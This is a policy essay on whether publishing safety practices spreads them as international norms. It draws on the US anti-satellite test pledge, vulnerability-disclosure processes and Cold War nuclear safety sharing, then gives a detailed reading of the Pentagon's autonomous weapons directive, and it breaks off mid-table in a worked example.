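# Publishing Safety Practices to Set International Norms

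## How a published safety practice can become an international norm

A safety practice is what an organisation does to find and limit dangers in its own technology. For example, armed forces review new weapons before deployment, and AI companies do the same with new models. An organisation can keep such a practice private, share it with a few peers or publish it. One reason to publish it is the hope that others will adopt it. The United States has been open about this aim for military AI. At a 2023 summit in The Hague, the US official Bonnie Jenkins invited all states "to join us in implementing international norms", according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*. Later that year, the Pentagon's news service described the American effort as one to build "strong norms" (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*).

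### Norms, standards and neighbouring acts

A norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies should behave, whether or not it is law. The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define it as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". A norm differs from a habit in that people feel they ought to follow it. Breaking a norm draws disapproval, and the breaker usually feels a need to explain. When US officials gave reasons for keeping land mines in South Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took those explanations as evidence of an emerging norm against mines.

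A standard is a written specification that others can apply and an outsider can check them against. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) places standards between norms and regulations, because they are more explicit than most norms and compliance is voluntary until a law incorporates them. A practice newly published by its first publisher (the state or company that discloses before its peers do) is one organisation's account of its own conduct. It is not yet a norm, and usually not a standard either. It may later become a standard without becoming a norm, if firms use the specification but nobody blames those who ignore it. A norm can also exist without a standard. Many governments accept that people must exercise judgment over the use of force, but the phrase in American policy, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's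 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out.

A published safety practice describes how an organisation looks for problems and who decides what to do about them. Published test results, by contrast, report what the organisation found in a particular system, and open-sourcing releases the technology itself, along with its dangers. Signing a treaty creates obligations under international law, whereas an organisation that publishes its procedure binds no one else and can usually change it alone.

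Most of the evidence in the following sections comes from three cases. One is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023. It requires extra approval from top officials for certain autonomous weapons. In mid-2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

In 2023, the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding list of practices. Vergun reported that 47 states had endorsed it by November of that year.

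A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers and what it will do about any it finds. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the responsible scaling policy (RSP), in September 2023.

### Four routes to influence

Drafting a policy takes time and legal skill, so an organisation that needs one will often start from an existing policy. The best measurements of this habit come from trade agreements, because hundreds of them are public and cover similar ground. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, compared several hundred and found that most took the overwhelming majority of their content word for word from earlier agreements. In at least a hundred cases the share was 80 percent or more, according to the abstract of their later article, reproduced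 in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019). One agreement between Canada and Peru even has annexes listing the "Schedule of Colombia", a country Canada was negotiating with at the time.

States may copy treaty language because it is convenient or because a stronger party insists on its own text. Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal tested these explanations in *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*. They took the labour and environmental clauses from a sample of 348 agreements, linked agreements whose clauses shared many five-word sequences, and modelled how the links had formed. Efficiency explained the pattern, and the power of rich states had no systematic importance. The finding is relevant here because these clauses resemble safety policies more than tariff schedules do, since they use general language and lie outside the main business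 of the treaty.

Copying does not spread a practice to an institution that has no document to write. The states in these studies had already decided to make a trade agreement, whereas a military with no plan for a policy on autonomous weapons saves no work by borrowing one. Borrowing also saves less work when the text is full of references to the publisher's own offices. And states may copy the words without adopting the conduct. Peacock and colleagues warn that a standard clause can serve as "window dressing" for states that want to appear attentive without giving anything up.

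**Becoming the obvious point of agreement.** Sometimes each party would rather use its own procedure but would accept another's for the sake of having a common one. Game theorists call this situation the Battle of the Sexes. Suppose that states A and B each rank the possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

| | B uses A's practice | B uses B's practice |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's practice** | A: 4, B: 3 | A: 2, B: 2 |
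| **A uses B's practice** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 3, B: 4 |

Either common practice is stable because neither state gains by abandoning it unilaterally. If A publishes first and B believes that A will not change course, B follows, because doing so yields 3 rather than 2. When there are many parties and no time to negotiate, they have a similar reason to adopt a text that everyone already knows, even if they would have written it differently.

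This route fails when B gains nothing from matching A's practice. Büthe and Mattli recount that during the great Baltimore fire of the early twentieth century, crews from other cities stood idle because their hoses did not fit the local hydrants. Two militaries with different review procedures face no such immediate problem. If B thinks that A's review slows A down, B may even prefer to have no review, and then A's publication does not change B's choice. A and B can also agree on a phrase but disagree about its meaning, which is a real risk with terms such as "human judgment".

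**Pressure on companies that have not published.** Once one company has published its procedure, journalists, customers and legislators can ask its rivals why they have not. Finnemore and Sikkink give three reasons why states yield to such pressure: they want legitimacy at home and abroad, they want to belong, and their leaders want to be well thought of. This pressure does not depend on anyone liking the first company's procedure, and a rival may respond by publishing a different one.

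Embarrassment does not work when the silent party does not care what the audience thinks, or when its peers are silent too. In 2026 the United States and China both stayed out of the joint declaration at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported. The REAIM documents are separate from the American declaration, but the episode is relevant to both because a government is much harder to embarrass when its chief rival has made the same choice.

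Lawmakers who have to regulate an unfamiliar technology can adopt wording that practitioners already use. This is routine for product standards, and a World Trade Organization agreement requires members to base technical regulations on international standards whenever possible. Members have no comparable obligation to follow a practice merely because a ministry or company has published it.

Lawmakers cannot do much with a text that contains nothing they can enforce. The declaration begins by stating that military use of AI "can and should be ethical, responsible, and enhance international security", which is an aim without a test of compliance. Borrowing also fails when the people with a say over the law want a different kind of instrument. A representative of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the declaration "an attempt to radically undermine" that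 project, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). The treaty's supporters would give up much of what they are asking for if they adopted the American wording.

### The norm life cycle

These routes explain why a single state or company might adopt another's practice. Finnemore and Sikkink's theory describes how a norm spreads through a whole population in three stages. In the first, emergence, committed advocates whom they call norm entrepreneurs work through an organisation that gives them access to decision-makers and persuade some states to take the lead. In the second, the cascade, these states and their allies press the remaining states to conform, and adoption speeds up. In the third, internalisation, people stop debating the norm and comply almost automatically.

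A norm reaches a tipping point between emergence and cascade. In the studies they reviewed, this rarely happened before a third of all states had adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, about a third of the total at the time, and some 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. In May 1997, 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines, and by December 124 had joined the Ottawa treaty.

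Which states adopt a norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain were critical to the mine ban because they produced mines. The cascade went ahead even after the United States had refused to support the treaty, so unanimity was unnecessary. Finnemore and Sikkink also report two hypotheses that are directly useful to a first publisher: that clear and specific norms do better than ambiguous ones, and that norms spread more readily from states that others regard as successful.

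The one-third figure needs care because nobody has explained why tipping occurs or how to predict it, as Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge. Many emergent norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement, for example, failed internationally although many of its organisers also campaigned for suffrage and against slavery. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the declaration, about a quarter of the United Nations' members. How many of the countries that build autonomous weapons were among them is a better sign of whether a cascade is near than the total.

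### First movers in standard-setting

In *Setting International Standards* (2003), Mattli and Büthe study a narrower setting, the committees that write international product standards, and find less persuasion and more organised self-interest. Their theory starts from the Battle of the Sexes game, in which everyone gains from a common standard, but whoever gets their own specification accepted avoids the cost of switching. They then ask who gets to move first.

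They argue that the party with the most influence over international standards is the one whose domestic institutions fit the international ones. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission produce about 80 percent of international product standards. Their committees settle a standard's scope early and its details later, and they do not normally reopen earlier decisions. A firm therefore needs early news of a proposal and a national delegation that presents a single position. European countries usually have a single national standards body that provides both. The United States has hundreds of competing standards bodies, which treat information about new proposals as a benefit for their own members.

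Büthe and Mattli tested this by surveying firms in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain, and received 1,385 responses. American firms reported more often than European ones that initial proposals differed from their existing practices, whereas early drafts should have resembled American practice if market size decided the outcome. Both American and European firms rated involvement, especially early involvement, as by far the most important reason for their successes. These are firms' own reports from 2001 and 2002, and they come from a field with a recognised forum, while governments still disagree about which forum should write the rules for military AI.

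A first mover in this sense need not be the first to publish. A ministry can release its procedure years before anyone else and still arrive late or divided when a committee begins drafting. The two theories make different predictions when a prominent state publishes a clear practice and then neglects the drafting meetings. Under the life cycle theory, the practice still has a fair chance of influence, since prominence and clarity both help a norm spread. Mattli and Büthe would expect the final text to resemble the practice of whoever attended.

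The life cycle and standard-setting accounts also differ about resistance. In the life cycle, opposition should weaken as more states adopt, because staying out becomes embarrassing. In standard-setting, a state that would be burdened by switching has reason to fight over whose text prevails, however many others have accepted it. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites an analyst who says Beijing feared the framework would entrench the advantages of early movers. If the analyst is right, China's absence from the 2026 REAIM document fits the standard-setting account somewhat better. But this is one outsider's interpretation of a government's motives, and the same analyst also mentions doubts about vague principles.

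### Three tests of influence

To judge whether a published safety practice influenced a similar later policy, the first publisher can check whether the policy was adopted after publication, whether it borrows wording or structure, and whether a common cause could explain both texts. Without these checks, the publisher may count every similar later policy as a success.

The order of events can rule out influence but cannot establish it. Finnemore and Sikkink report that, until 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. So a country that did so in 1920, after New Zealand had become the first, was not necessarily following New Zealand's example.

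Shared wording is better evidence of influence. Peacock and colleagues distinguish boilerplate, which is nearly identical language, from a template, which shares content but not phrasing. Boilerplate is stronger evidence of a particular source than a template is, since two competent drafters may both think of testing, training and senior approval. Arbitrary matches are the most telling. Büthe and Mattli observe that engineers who work separately on the same problem often produce different standards, so an odd definition or a copied mistake, such as the mention of Colombia in the treaty with Peru, is unlikely to be a coincidence. The absence of shared wording proves less, because a rival under pressure may write its own policy from scratch. In that case, its public explanation of why it acted is the better evidence.

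Countries can also arrive at similar practices because they shared a scare, used the same advisers, or had people with similar professional training. The AI principles of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) show how the cause can be uncertain. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and NATO published its own in October 2021. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* calls the two sets "substantially similar". The timing and the similarity both suggest American influence. But the United States is a member of NATO, and its officials could have pressed for the same principles inside the alliance even if the Pentagon had never released them.

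## Judging in advance whether others will follow: earlier cases outside AI

Once others have adopted a similar practice, the first publisher can test its influence by comparing dates and wording and by looking for common causes. Before publishing, it can only estimate whether others will follow, and the best guide is what happened to earlier publishers. Three useful cases come from the United States. In 2022 it promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests. In 2017 it published its process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws. During the Cold War it used the main alternative to publishing, sharing nuclear safety practices privately with governments it chose.

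### The pledge not to destroy satellites

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies from the earth to its target without first entering orbit. When it hits, the satellite breaks into fragments that can circle the earth for years and damage other spacecraft. Four states have destroyed their own satellites with missiles: the United States, Russia, China and India. Russia did so in November 2021. In April 2022 Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would conduct no more destructive tests of this kind and called on other governments to make the same commitment.

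The United States pledged not to do something, without publishing how the Pentagon reviews a missile test or who can stop one. Another government can therefore copy the pledge in a sentence, without creating an office or hiring anyone. A breach would also be hard to hide, because several governments and private companies track debris in orbit. A procedure for reviewing dangerous technology has neither advantage, so the pledge's record is an optimistic comparison for anyone planning to publish one.

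Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022) lists nine states that had joined by early December 2022: Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and, a week before the UN vote, France. All except Switzerland are close security partners of the United States. None had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, so joining did not require any of them to end an existing practice.

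The United States also took its text to the United Nations. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted the American draft by 154 votes to 8 with 10 abstentions, as reported in SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. It was the first time the committee had called for a ban on such tests, according to Foye and Rosa Hernández (2022), in *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*, who add that the resolution is not legally binding. The full Assembly voted on 7 December. The official record, the UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), gives the position of every member:

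| Vote | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 155 | The United States, all nine states that had joined its pledge, and 145 others |
| Against | 9 | Belarus, Bolivia, Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia, Syria |
| Abstaining | 9 | India, Laos, Madagascar, Pakistan, Serbia, Sri Lanka, Sudan, Togo, Zimbabwe |
| Not voting | 20 | North Korea and 19 others |

The large vote in favour is weaker evidence than it appears, because only one of the four states that have destroyed satellites, the United States, supported the resolution. Russia and China opposed it, and India abstained. These are what Finnemore and Sikkink call critical states, since the restraint cannot keep debris out of orbit unless they observe it.

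The other difficulty is that states can vote for a commitment without making it themselves. About 80 percent of the UN's members voted to call on all states to give up these tests, but only ten, or about 5 percent, had given them up. Norms have tended to tip at one-third, which is far below the first figure and far above the second. Some states did make the commitment later. Lithuania co-sponsored the resolution and afterwards announced its own commitment in the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Lithuania commits not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests*. To count accurately, a publisher needs to distinguish from the start between those who endorse a practice and those who commit to it.

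The pledge does fairly well on the three tests of influence. All the other commitments came after the American one. The wording is also distinctive, because "destructive direct-ascent" leaves out missiles that deliberately miss, weapons that manoeuvre in orbit, and lasers and jamming. Governments that drafted a restraint independently could have drawn the line in many places, and Lithuania drew it exactly where the United States had. The same phrase in the resolution is not evidence of influence, because the United States wrote the draft. The Russian test is an obvious common cause, since it gave every government with satellites a reason to want restraint, but it does not explain why nine of them chose the same narrow form within eight months.

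So the United States very probably influenced what these governments promised, but there is much less reason to think it changed their behavior. Canada and New Zealand were not about to shoot down satellites in 2022, and presumably would not have done so later even if Harris had said nothing.

Russia and China refused even though debris endangers their satellites as well as American ones. The restraint covers only testing, so states can keep their missiles, but a state that is less sure of its missiles gives up more by agreeing not to test them. The United States had destroyed one satellite in a test in 1985 and another, a failing spy satellite, in 2008, and could stop without losing much. Russia and China also had their own proposal to defend, a draft treaty on weapons in space that they first put forward in 2008. One would expect this resistance from Mattli and Büthe's account of standard-setting.

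### The process for disclosing software flaws

Intelligence agencies look for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an intruder can use to break in. An agency that finds one can tell the software's maker, who will repair it for everybody, or keep quiet and use it for spying. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House released its charter on 15 November 2017, with a statement that Sauter (2017) reproduced in *Document* the same day.

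This case is closer than the satellite pledge to what an AI company or a defence ministry would do, because the United States disclosed how it makes a decision. The charter named the government bodies that take part in the deliberations, as The Cipher Brief noted, but the individual decisions stayed secret.

The United States does not seem to have published the charter mainly to lead other countries. The process itself dated from the Obama administration. According to The Washington Times (2017), the release came amid growing concern that the government was hoarding flaws and had lost control of classified hacking tools, which attackers then used against victims in the United States and abroad. A government facing such criticism has good domestic reasons to explain itself. Foreign readers can borrow the text whatever the motive, but nobody was campaigning for the charter as the United States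 campaigned for the satellite pledge.

Britain followed on 29 November 2018, when GCHQ (2018), the British signals intelligence agency, and its National Cyber Security Centre first publicly described their own "Equities Process". SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* compared the two releases and put the gap between them at exactly one year and two weeks.

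The British process differs from the American one in that it belongs to GCHQ, whereas the American charter brings several parts of the government into the decision. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* describes three bodies that have to approve decisions: a technical panel, an equity board and an oversight committee. They review every decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence arrives. GCHQ may keep a flaw secret only if there is a clear and overriding national security reason, according to *The Equities Process* from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), an independent body that oversees the British intelligence agencies.

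The best evidence of borrowing is the word "equity". In American official language, an equity is an interest an agency has at stake in a decision, but GCHQ uses the word for the vulnerability itself. Two agencies are unlikely to have independently chosen such an odd term for a software flaw, so one probably took it from the other, or both took it from shared work. But British and American signals intelligence agencies have worked together since the 1940s, so they could have shared the word long before anyone published a charter.

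An interview also provides direct evidence that Britain's practice was older than its publication. Soon after the American release, and a year before GCHQ officially described Britain's process, The Cipher Brief interviewed Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, about how that process worked. The American charter therefore cannot have caused Britain to start weighing up flaws in this way, and at most helped persuade Britain to talk about it.

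Even that is uncertain, because other pressures also favoured publication. WannaCry, an attack that used one of the leaked American tools, disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. In September 2018 the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, asked governments to adopt and publish such processes. The alliance's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* presented the British release as in line with that request. The order of events fits American influence, and the American precedent must have made publication look less risky to GCHQ. But alarm over WannaCry and the alliance's request might have led to publication without it.

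Few other governments followed quickly. When the Tech Accord made its request, ten months after the American release, only a few countries had acknowledged having a process. Canada's signals intelligence agency later published an "Equities Management Framework", keeping the American term "equities", and its Australian counterpart published "Responsible Release Principles". Both countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States and Britain, so the practice of publishing spread between agencies that already knew a good deal about one another's methods.

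Outsiders can compare governments' published policies but not how governments carry them out. Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ's Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, complained that there was little data on how the American process worked, and suggested that the United States might learn something from how Britain handled the problem. In one respect Britain had gone further than the United States, whose lead it had followed. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, GCHQ confirmed in November 2018 that IPCO would oversee how the British process operated in practice. A first publisher should expect that followers may add a safeguard the original lacks, and that critics at home will then ask for it too.

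### Nuclear safety practices shared in private

During the Cold War the United States also passed safety knowledge directly to chosen governments. The exchange with France is unusually well documented because the American papers are now declassified. *Military Relations with France* (Rogers, 1971), a cable from the then secretary of state to the embassy in Paris, contains the text of a letter setting out which nuclear safety procedures and systems the two sides could discuss. The United States would share nothing classified as Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, legal categories that roughly cover the design of nuclear weapons and their military use.

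The French wanted other kinds of help more than help with safety. In September 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, met the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, and listed his country's needs in order of priority, according to a record attached to Scowcroft (1973), *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*. The list began with help in choosing between warhead designs, followed by multiple warheads, missile design, aids for penetrating defences, and intelligence on Soviet anti-missile systems, and did not include safety. In March 1974 a Pentagon officer noted that French political leaders did not regard the programme on safety and warhead handling as particularly valuable, according to the summaries in the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*.

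The French hoped for "negative guidance" on warheads, in which American experts would look at French plans and warn of mistakes without supplying a design. Schlesinger thought this could probably be done legally but called it delicate. The request had nothing to do with safety, but it shows how a safety exchange can lead to requests for other kinds of help. The American government had to decide each time how much help to give.

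The United States again limited its help in 1975, after France had sent a long list of topics. In *Cooperation Programs with the French*, Kissinger advised President Ford against discussing subjects that needed the approval of Congress or that might expose American weapon designs or intelligence on the Soviet Union. That excluded help with warhead design and the testing of French devices in Nevada. Ford approved an expanded programme of missile assistance and, separately, help with underground testing. Kissinger's instructions on testing, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*, allowed American officials to share information classified up to Secret, but still no Restricted Data, on instruments and on containing the explosion. The purpose was to make French underground tests safer and to encourage France to stop testing in the atmosphere.

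France did move its tests underground after 1974. The timing is evidence against a large American influence on the decision, because Galley had already told Schlesinger in 1973 that France expected to test underground after its 1974 series. American help may have made the change easier, since Galley also mentioned unsolved technical problems, such as how to measure the size of an underground explosion. The wording test can't be applied because Galley promised that there would be "no written trace" of the assistance, so there is no French text to compare. Public protest is a possible common cause. Galley worried that an early announcement would increase public pressure to cancel the 1974 atmospheric tests, and such pressure would have given France a reason to test underground even without American help.

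Private sharing let the United States slow or stop the flow of information to France, which it could not have done with published documents. In March 1974, when Washington was unhappy with France's behaviour at an energy conference, the Pentagon planned to freeze or slow both the missile and the safety programmes. A year later Kissinger told Schlesinger that they should "dribble this out so we look forthcoming but maintain control and leverage". But using safety information as leverage means withholding it at times when it might prevent an accident.

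Secrecy also ruled out any wider effect. Schlesinger kept the American papers on the enlarged programme in a single file. According to the summary of Handyside (1972), in *Guidance on Nuclear Weapons Safety Talks with French*, the United States kept Britain generally informed of the safety talks and did not plan to tell the French that it was doing so. A third country could not have imitated an arrangement it had never heard of, and no one could have criticised a government for falling short of it. Selective sharing can improve one recipient's practice, but a norm can form only if others know about the practice.

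Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries began cooperating on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. China was a latecomer in all these fields and eager to learn, including about safety, while the United States was pre-eminent. The French leadership had a different aim, although neither country doubted American expertise. The comparison with France is loose because the exchanges with China covered civil safety, not the handling of warheads.

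### A checklist for the first publisher

Five questions help to predict whether others will follow. The cases support them very unevenly:

| Question | What favours adoption | Cases behind it |
|---|---|---|
| What standing does the publisher have? | Intended followers trust it or want to learn from it | All three |
| What does copying cost? | Followers have little to build or give up | Satellites and software flaws |
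| Can outsiders observe compliance? | A breach would be visible | Satellites only |
| Do rivals gain from the same rule? | It costs them no more than it costs the publisher | Satellites only, where the answer was no |
| Is a forum ready to take up the text? | An existing body can debate it and vote | Satellites only |

Standing appears to have the broadest support, but the publisher in every case was the United States. The cases show that American partners tend to follow the United States, but not how a small state or a private company would fare. A large market share may not give a company the standing of an ally. Standing also depends on the subject and the audience. American prestige in space did not persuade Russia or China, and France respected American nuclear expertise but cared little for the part that concerned safety.

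Governments and companies are more likely to adopt a practice that requires little change, but their adoption is also less valuable. The states that joined the satellite pledge had no tests to cancel, and Britain already had a process for software flaws. Before publishing, a publisher can privately ask friendly governments or companies whether they already follow a similar practice without publishing it. Those that do are the most likely to follow early. If the aim is to change behaviour, though, the publisher should instead count the organisations that would have to start doing something new.

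The evidence that visibility leads others to follow is weaker than it looks. Debris makes a destructive test visible, but that does not prove that visibility persuaded anyone to join the pledge, and Britain published its process even though outsiders cannot see the individual decisions. A publisher can probably expect others to adopt the wording of an unobservable practice, but it cannot expect to find out whether they mean it unless they accept an inspector such as IPCO.

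When judging whether rivals will follow, it is more useful to compare what each side would give up, given the tests already completed and any competing draft texts, than to ask only whether they would benefit if everyone complied. Russia and China refused even though they would have had less debris to worry about. A publisher that has finished its dangerous work and then proposes that everyone stop should expect resistance from those that have not finished theirs. However, one such refusal is weak evidence for a general rule.

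A forum can make a text known quickly. The satellite restraint went from an American speech to a vote of 155 states in under eight months, because the First Committee meets every autumn and the United States was entitled to put a draft before it. No comparable body took up the American charter on software flaws, and the countries that followed it did so slowly and all belonged to one alliance. The brevity of the satellite pledge, or the effort American diplomats put into it, may explain the difference just as much. A forum also has to suit the text, since governments can vote for a one-line restraint much more easily than for a procedure that refers to one ministry's internal offices.

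To turn the answers into an estimate, the publisher can list the states or companies whose adoption would make a difference, go through the questions for each one, and write down how many it expects to follow and by when. It should do this before publication, because afterwards it will be strongly tempted to count every similar policy as evidence that others followed.

For a review procedure, the software-flaw case is the better starting point. It suggests that a few close partners will follow within a year or two, most of them with something similar already in place, and that rivals will not follow early on. A brief text and a forum willing to take it up would justify a higher estimate. There is also reason to lower the estimate, because the American charter is a case people remember. There may be many procedures that a government published and nobody copied, and these leave little to study.

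## Choosing how much to disclose: the US directive on autonomous weapons

A government or company that expects others to follow its example still has to decide how much to disclose. The American charter on software flaws disclosed the procedure but not the decisions. The Pentagon had made much the same choice five years earlier, when it published its directive on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, credits the United States with being the first country to publish such a detailed policy.

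### A ladder of disclosure

An organisation that reviews dangerous technology can disclose its review at five levels, which run roughly from the least sensitive to the most:

| What the publisher discloses | What outsiders can do with it | The directive |
|---|---|---|
| That a review exists | Ask other states or companies whether they have one | Public since 2012 |
| The criteria | Dispute the standards or adopt them | Public since 2012 |
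| The steps and decision-makers | Build a similar procedure and know whom to hold responsible | Public since 2012, in more detail since 2023 |
| Aggregate results, such as the number of reviews and refusals | Tell whether the review is in use and whether it ever stops anything | One statement in 2019, refusals to comment in 2023 |
| Individual decisions | Check whether the reviewers applied the criteria properly | Not public |

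A defence ministry that wants to set up a similar review needs to know the criteria, the steps and who makes the decisions. To judge whether the review is worth copying, it also needs to know the results of past reviews, because a procedure can look impressive even if officials have never used it.

Publishing the results of reviews is more dangerous than publishing the criteria, which reveal little about any particular weapon. An enemy could learn from a decision about one missile what the missile recognises and when it breaks off an attack. The number of reviews reveals less, although a change from none to several would suggest that the military is close to fielding something new.

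A publisher can also tell a small audience more than it tells the world. Until the end of 2029, the Pentagon must send Congress's defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and it must notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Some legislators may therefore learn results that foreign governments cannot.

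### Definitions and human judgment

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone has switched it on, is able to "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon can begin an attack without permission, but a person can stop the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target, even if the missile has advanced software and steers itself after launch.

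Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, compares the 2023 directive line by line with the 2012 original, which a Pentagon working group drafted under Scharre's leadership. The 2012 version did not define "specific target group", which caused considerable confusion. The 2023 version counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but not a model of tank. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification because it settles how much a weapon can do by itself before it counts as autonomous.

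The directive requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both versions use this phrase without defining it. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

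In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, gives examples of what the phrase allows. One is the Navy's Phalanx gun, which protects ships from missiles and normally fires under a person's direct control. If more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode. The human judgment then consists of the commander's decision to use the gun and the operator's decision to switch modes.

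A future air-to-air missile might look for its own target after launch, with no way for anyone to overrule it. Horowitz thinks such a missile would also meet the requirement, since a commander would have authorised the use of force and a person would have fired it. The directive therefore does not require a "human in the loop", in the sense of someone who approves each attack, though many people believe it does. According to Horowitz, many people inside the Pentagon even thought the 2012 text prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside seemed to imagine a stockpile of killer robots. Publishing a text evidently does not ensure that people understand it, even those who have to apply it.

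### Testing duties

The testing rules apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those that need no special approval. Developers must check the hardware and software and then test the whole weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must also look for unanticipated behaviour. If engineers change the weapon after its initial operational tests, they must show that the change has not weakened its critical safety features.

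The tests should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. The limit on area was new in 2023, and Scharre concludes from it that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is free to roam without limits on time or area.

Other wording became softer. In the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), testing had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended. The 2023 text also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, but gives no number for what is acceptable.

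### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Some autonomous weapons also need senior review, in which top officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. The 2023 text exempts four kinds:

- weapons that are only semi-autonomous and have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people;
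- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, which includes some forms of electronic attack.

The Pentagon added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". A robot dog that carries supplies could have an autonomous cannon to protect itself, move close to enemy tanks and attack them, even though no senior official had reviewed the weapon. The tanks would count as equipment, although they normally have people inside.

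The 2023 text also widened the exemption for defending bases. A supervised weapon no longer has to be in the same place as the people it protects. Scharre notes that under the old rule, someone on the spot could shut down a weapon that malfunctioned.

Other changes made the review harder to avoid. An approved weapon needs approval again if engineers substantially alter it, for example by giving it new kinds of targets. Officials must also document why they think a weapon is exempt. Before 2023, no step in the buying process required anyone to consider whether a weapon needed senior review.

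The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 clause named three officials who could request a waiver, joined by "and". The 2023 clause names four, joined by "or", so in theory a single official can now make the request.

The old clause also barred the Deputy Secretary from waiving the legal review, and the new one omits this restriction. This may matter little in practice, because a separate paragraph, which the waiver clause does not mention, still requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon that the military buys or modifies. But a foreign ministry that copied only the waiver clause would lose the legal review requirement without noticing.

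### A worked example

Suppose the US Army wants a munition that flies to an area, searches for military vehicles and attacks any it recognises, without human supervision. Under the directive, the Army can research the idea, build prototypes and experiment with them without senior review until it wants to start formal development. Formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B for a major programme, and after the preliminary design review for a smaller one.

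At that point the Army can use the flowchart in the 2023 text. It begins with four screening questions, and a yes to any of them means the munition does not need senior review. A fifth question, for weapons that go through the review, is whether they were approved.

1. Does an earlier approval cover the munition, or will the Army use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? No. It is new, and the operator chooses an area and a type of target, not particular vehicles. If the operator had selected one formation of tanks, the answer would be yes.
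2. Is it an operator-supervised system that defends crewed platforms or installations against sudden or massed attacks? No, because nobody supervises it and it goes out to attack.
3. Is it an operator-supervised system that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels? No, for the same reasons.
4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force? No, because it destroys vehicles and can kill the people inside.

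The Army therefore sends a request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, whose Emerging Capabilities Policy Office handles it. A working group of officials from across the department advises the reviewers, and three people must approve at each stage:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
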